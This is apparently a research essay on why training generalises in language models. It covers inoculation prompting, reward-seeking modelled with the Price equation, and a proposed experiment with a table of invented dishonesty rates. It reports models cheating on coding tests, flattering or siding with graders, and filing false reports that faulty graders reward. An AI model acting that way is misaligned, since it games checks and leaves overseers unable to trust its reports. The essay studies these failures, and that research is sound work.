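If an inoculation prompt works by making bad behaviour less surprising, the prompts that most reliably produce the behaviour in an untrained model should work best. Wichers and colleagues found this pattern in four of their five tests, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The exception was Qwen 2 on the programming problems, where none of the prompts made the untrained model cheat, yet they still reduced cheating after training. The researchers think the model had not yet learned to follow instructions and may have learned to do so from the same data. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also found that many such prompts fail to bring out the behaviour they describe, possibly because the models refuse harmful requests.

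Small changes in wording can matter more than we would expect from the explanation. In another experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained a model on data that taught it to agree with users. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well as an inoculation prompt, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective.

Prompts can also still bring out the bad behaviour. Tan and colleagues used the prompt "You write insecure code" to bring back the broad hostility of a model trained on insecure code, although the prompt contains no request for hostility and did not appear in training. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation replaced a general tendency to misbehave with a greater tendency to obey explicit requests for bad behaviour. An operator with bad aims would get worse behaviour from these two models than from a model not trained on the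 data.

The same reasoning suggests that a developer should delete a guiding text before training a model on good behaviour. If every honest answer in the data follows an instruction to be honest, the instruction accounts for the honesty, and the model may learn little about what to do without it. The language experiments give no reason to think the effect is limited to bad behaviour, since speaking Spanish is neither good nor bad.

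Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic also trained the model on answers in which it behaved well despite an instruction to stop at nothing to achieve its goals, and this reduced misalignment further. The surprise explanation predicts this result, because good behaviour is least expected after such an instruction, so training pushes the model towards it most strongly. The model also practises acting against the apparent wishes of whoever wrote the prompt, which is closer to what an internalized norm requires.

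### A habit of pleasing evaluators

Even broad transfer could also come from learning to satisfy a judge, since a person or an automated system judges the answers in most of this training. A model that learns to work out what the judge wants and provide it will also behave well in situations unlike its training data, as long as it expects the judge to prefer good behaviour there. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 sided with its grader more as training went on, which supports this possibility.

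Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives this objection a mathematical basis. It introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The underlying idea resembles natural selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested a related tool from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, on small language models. In its simplest form, for a trait that a response either has or lacks, the equation is

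$$\Delta \bar{T} = \text{Cov}(w, T).$$

Here $T$ is 1 if a response has the trait and 0 if it does not, $\bar{T}$ is the share of responses that have it, and $w$ is the factor by which a training step multiplies a response's probability. Suppose half of a model's responses flatter the grader, and a step multiplies the probability of those responses by 1.1 and that of the others by 0.9. The covariance is 0.05, and the share of flattering responses rises from 50% to 55%. This can happen even if the flattery did not earn the reward. In the experiments, reward depended on the quality of the response, but traits that tended to accompany quality also became more common. A trait that no response shows cannot spread, even if it would be highly rewarded.

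Van der Weij and colleagues predict that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 tasks. If they are all of one kind, a rule that suits only that kind can earn reward 1,000 times, as often as a habit of pleasing the grader. If they are split evenly among 100 kinds, each specialized rule can earn reward only ten times, while the habit can still earn it 1,000 times. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety makes reward-seeking prevail even if it is very rare at the start.

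This complicates training a general norm, because variety also seems to make good behaviour transfer. Kutasov and colleagues gave models a wider range of system prompts and descriptions of tools they did not need, and the models improved faster on the fictional dilemmas. The same variety could strengthen an honest disposition or a habit of pleasing graders.

A norm of honesty also works in many environments, so if the grader always rewards honesty, the prediction does not distinguish reward-seeking from honesty. If the grader mistakenly rewards a false report in 20 of the 1,000 tasks, a reward-seeking model earns more on those tasks than an honest one. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that inoculation prompting can narrow this gap. When the prompt explicitly instructs the model to do what the faulty grader rewards, a model that follows legitimate instructions also earns the reward,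 so training no longer favours the reward-seeking model.

The objection applies less directly to the advice set, because Kutasov and colleagues used it to train the model to imitate finished answers and did not reward the model's own attempts. But imitation could still teach a model what Anthropic likes to see. Some of the documents in their other experiments said explicitly that Anthropic wants Claude to have a certain trait. Kutasov and colleagues also say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to exploit its rewards in environments that encourage this.

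Reinforcement learning does not always produce a measurable preference for the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The paper did not find this preference. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform, or its graders may have made fewer exploitable mistakes.

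### A test that could answer the objection

To find out what advice training teaches, a researcher could combine it with the method used on o3. Some copies of a model would train on the advice set and others would not. The researcher would then give each copy documents describing what its grader and its developer want, varying the descriptions between copies. Finally, the researcher would test every copy on tasks, such as reporting a failed experiment, that resemble neither the advice nor the fictional dilemmas. The table shows the share of dishonest reports we might expect under each explanation.

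| Invented rates of dishonest reports (%) | Grader wants honesty, developer wants success | Grader wants success, developer wants honesty | Both want success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without advice training | 30 | 35 | 45 |
| Advice taught a norm of honesty | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Advice taught the model to please graders | 4 | 60 | 62 |
| Advice taught the model to please its developer | 60 | 4 | 62 |

The last column is the hardest test, because neither party gives the model a reason to be honest. It also tests whether the guiding text taught deference, because a deferential model would report success when everyone in charge wanted it to. If honesty improved in all three columns, the guiding text would have changed something that does not depend on what the evaluator wants.

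A failure in the last column would be harder to interpret than a success, because reading thousands of documents in which the developer prefers false reports could itself weaken a norm of honesty. Lewis's sorcerer similarly changes the glass as someone strikes it. To check for this, the researcher could give the same copies a task with no grader and no connection to the developer. If they were honest there but not in the main test, the documents had left the norm in place, and the copies had departed from it to suit the developer.
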